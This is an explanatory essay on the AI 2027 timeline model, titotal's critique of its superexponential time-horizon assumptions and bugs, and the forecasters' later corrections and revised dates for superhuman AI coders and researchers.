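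The simulation started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In some runs the doubling time stayed the same. In others, which the team called superexponential, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Each kind of run got 40% to 45% of the probability. Under the second assumption, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

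Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. After that the formula gives meaningless results. When titotal entered 2030, it returned a horizon of −2542 − 11372i, a number with an imaginary part.

The table shows how much depends on the choice. It leaves out the model's other parts and counts ten years of work as 20,000 hours.

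| Starting horizon and target | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 250 hours | 206 months | just under 45 months |

Lifland's much higher target adds more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, and eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. The last row shows a test that a Reddit user ran with the team's code, starting from an AI that could barely do anything. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035.

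titotal accepted that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, but he wanted evidence for this one and found little. One of the team's arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That may be true of people, but titotal doubted it for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects.

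Lifland later made the team's best argument, which was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that a horizon can become infinite in a finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially. He concluded that the team should have given superexponential growth more weight. titotal had already objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means the AI could do a task that would take a person forever.

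Even if Lifland is right, his argument does not support the assumption that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the horizon would reach 250 hours in 36 months, and at 20% it would take 20 months. The original code used 10% in every superexponential run, so the published range of dates left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty. Lifland had added a range for the percentage by the time titotal published.

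### Checking the model against the past

The model also assumed that AI would speed up the research that improves AI. Each simulated day counted for about 1.1 days of progress at the start, and for more as the AI improved. The speedup applied to every run, so even the "exponential" ones grew faster than exponentially.

titotal ran this part backwards. If the formula was right about the future, it should also have given sensible speeds for the past, but it implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up one part of it, the search for better algorithms, by 3% to 30%. The full curves also fitted METR's past measurements badly, the superexponential one worst. The team later traced much of the problem to a bug. Lifland admitted that they had not run the model backwards before publishing it.

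The team's preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", had a different problem. It began by predicting when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR also wrote. The team fitted past scores to an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling can rarely be estimated from the data until growth has clearly begun to slow, so the team assumed a ceiling of 2.0, above the target score of 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve was already close to it, which he did not believe either. With a ceiling of 1.4, the method would have predicted that AI would never reach the target.

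None of this affected the forecast, because the simulation did not use the curve. Each forecaster entered a range of dates instead. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the curve had informed his estimate. titotal at first accused the team of leaving these dates out of their write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. He still thought readers would think the simulation used the curve.

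After the benchmark, the model included another time-horizon calculation and a series of further "gaps", such as working on larger and more complicated programs. The forecasters estimated each one directly, for a total of about 24 months. titotal could not say whether these guesses were wrong, but he did not see how anyone could check them.

He also asked about a graph that team members had shared as evidence that AI was keeping up with their prediction. The graph did not come from the model. Lifland said it was meant to give "a rough sense", and after comparing it with runs of the simulation he agreed that it was not representative.

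### Six curves and a refusal

titotal then drew six curves, each of which someone could defend as fitting METR's data. He endorsed none of them and did not think them equally likely. The dates show when each curve reaches the two forecasters' targets.

| Curve | Jurkovic's target | Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 superexponential, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
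| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

METR had only 11 measurements, so its researchers declined to fit anything more complicated than an exponential. titotal showed how little such data can settle by fitting two curves with three parameters each. The curves matched the past measurements about equally well, but by 2030 one gave a time horizon of a few months and the other an infinite one.

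Later measurements have ruled out some of the six curves. The top two put the horizon at about 250 hours by the middle of 2026, but in May METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Growth from 15 minutes to 3.1 hours in about fourteen months implies a doubling time of just under four months, which is closest to the third curve. METR's long-run trend would have given one hour. titotal had criticised the team for starting from the recent doubling time instead of the long-run one. He was right that they had not justified this choice, but the recent doubling time was closer to what happened.

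After rejecting the team's model, titotal ended by saying, "I am not going to propose an alternate model." He thought any forecast of his would probably be shaky too, and that precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. He advised readers to choose plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid any that would fail badly if the forecast behind them was wrong. He did make two predictions, that AI would not improve itself explosively through better software alone and that nobody would soon build the diamond-like artificial bacteria found in some AI scenarios. The first contradicts an important part of AI 2027, and he gave no argument for it there.

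### "Challenge others to do better"

Lifland replied within hours for himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal and said the team would fix most of the mistakes, but he still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. He called the forecast "(unfortunately) the world's state-of-the-art" and challenged critics to do better.

A longer reply that the team published months later made clearer why he wanted titotal's probability of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Law school costs a great deal now and prepares a student for a career that lasts decades. A student who thinks there is a 10% chance of such AI arriving before graduation may still enrol, and one who thinks it 60% probably should not. A student who ignores the subject as too speculative is acting as if the chance were small. This is the argument that declining to give a number still implies one, and it applies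 better here than to extinction because the student has to decide by a deadline.

Lifland also found titotal's advice hard to follow. Extreme uncertainty could mean that such AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, which gives a 0.3% chance that it arrives during three years of law school. It could also mean giving some weight to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all predicted such AI within five years, which makes the chance far higher. titotal's advice works best for choices that people can divide, so it is more useful to a foundation that can spend half its money before 2030 than to a student deciding whether to enrol.

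Readers had the same argument. Ben West asked which model people should act on instead. Gregory Lewis replied that titotal had already answered by recommending plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, the approach of the RAND analysts described earlier. Another commenter, JWS, said that a bad model can be worse than none. That would be true for someone who had a sensible rough guess but left university because of a date produced by a bug.

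One reader who had commented on titotal's draft thought the model was best understood as a formal statement of what its authors already believed, and that it would not persuade anyone who doubted that AI was about to improve itself very quickly. On this view the model was useful for showing where the authors' date came from, but was not independent evidence for it. The team partly agreed, since one of their reasons for publishing was to let people see and criticise their assumptions. They also thought that intuition combined with a flawed model was better than intuition alone.

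*The practical value of flawed models*, an essay responding to titotal, took a position between the two sides. Its author called the critique phenomenal and had earlier run the simulation with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero, because that assumption seemed suspicious. But the essay defended the use of imperfect models. The author's experiment is a good example of their value, because a reader who distrusts one assumption in a published model can change it and see how the date changes, which isn't possible with a hunch.

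In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz credited both sides. He wrote that the way to get thoughtful criticism is to post a wrong answer at length on the internet and then listen.

### What the criticism changed

The team had offered money for corrections and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. They calculated that, in the time-horizon method with Lifland's figures, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These changes reflect everything titotal and Johnson had pointed out, plus a few smaller fixes of the team's own. Only one correction directly fixed a mistake titotal had found, the bug in how the model handles AI speeding up research, and it accounted for about nine of the 27 months.

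Lifland's first reply said that the critique would not significantly move the team's overall median. He later edited the reply to say that it might.

titotal did not need a forecast of his own to cause this change. He found an error in a calculation, and once the team had corrected it, their own code produced the new date. Critics of a p(doom) can rarely do the same, since most such estimates have no code to run again. Carlsmith's six premises come closer, because a critic can change one and multiply again, but the critic must then supply the new figure.

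The correction mattered only for decisions with a threshold probability between 30% and 55%. In 2025, Lifland's own median forecast was already 2030, later than the model's, because he had allowed for mistakes that nobody had found yet.

But 30% was only the model's new estimate, and titotal's other objections, to the shape of the curve and the guessed gaps, applied to it as much as to the old one. Anyone making plans who accepted all these objections had good reason to distrust both figures but could not tell from the critique whether the true chance was 3% or 50%.

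### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project then replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on 31 December, which predicted that AI would fully automate programming three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. An important reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. titotal had criticized the old model's treatment of this speedup.

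In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story with actual events. They estimated that, on measurable predictions, AI had progressed at about 65% of the story's pace, so a year of the story took about eighteen months. By July their estimate was closer to 75%.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. One change in the update was a shorter estimate of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4.

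In August the team stopped relying mainly on time horizons, for reasons close to titotal's. They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagreed so strongly about the shape of the curve that their forecasts gave very different dates. The team now preferred coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20. The simplest version of the forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, which he estimated at every five months. For uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028. People disagree less about the uplift needed than about the time horizon needed, but Kokotajlo based his estimate of current uplift partly on surveys of AI companies' staff, who may overestimate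 how much AI helps them.

The newest forecast came in November, just after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies an AI-driven speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Under even the most aggressive of the team's forecasts from three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

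Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by moving their dates much earlier. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI researchers that a company would choose, working without any people, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

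| Published | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 (Lifland's figures) |
| The same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 (all the authors) |

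The dates are not directly comparable because they refer to different milestones. But a superhuman researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, so the team now expects the harder achievement sooner than its corrected 2025 model predicted the easier one. If the team is right, the original forecast, bug included, was closer to the truth than the corrected one. That would not make titotal's objections wrong, because a flawed model can still produce an accurate forecast. Correcting one error can also make a forecast less accurate if other errors had been offsetting it.

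The surprise in November also supports titotal's wider claim that such models understate their uncertainty. The team had tested and rebuilt their model for over a year, yet it assigned a probability of less than 4% to the result METR reported three months later. Their first attempt to explain the failure reached no firm conclusion about which part of the model was at fault. But a planner who had taken titotal's advice as a reason to ignore 2027 would also have been unprepared. The team had warned against that mistake, and following titotal's advice properly would have avoided it.

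### Critics of the newest forecast

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, answered the November forecast with figures of his own. He had written an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, but later changed his mind. He had assumed that AI made each researcher seven times faster, in order to explain Anthropic's acceleration by AI assistance alone. He came to think this assumption was absurd because it implied that Anthropic would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. The 98% is consistent with a rule in which making researchers seven times faster is worth having 49 (7²) times as many of them.

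When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI rather than go back to an older model. By the same reasoning, AI made them about 1.3 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. He expected the true figure to be slightly higher.

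He also suspected that the wording of the question had inflated the larger figures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported working up to 12 times faster, but he doubted that they would have said "1,100% more productive", which means the same thing. The surveys of extinction risk found a similar gap between answers given as percentages and answers given as "1 in X".

Tadepalli's other explanation was computing power. If Anthropic had doubled the growth of the computing power it used for experiments, progress would have been about 1.24 times faster without any help from AI. Multiplying that by 1.12 gives 1.39, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but well short of its central estimate of 2. Readers can see how much he still has to explain because he gave figures instead of only calling METR's estimate too high.

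Tadepalli was less exact about the date itself. He wrote that he did not think superintelligence in 2027 was likely, so he disagrees with the author who said 65%. But the lowest forecast on the team was 35%, and someone who believed that could have written the same thing, so readers cannot tell from the remark how far he disagrees with that author.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", a rough bound just below the team's estimate. He advised planners to distrust any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.
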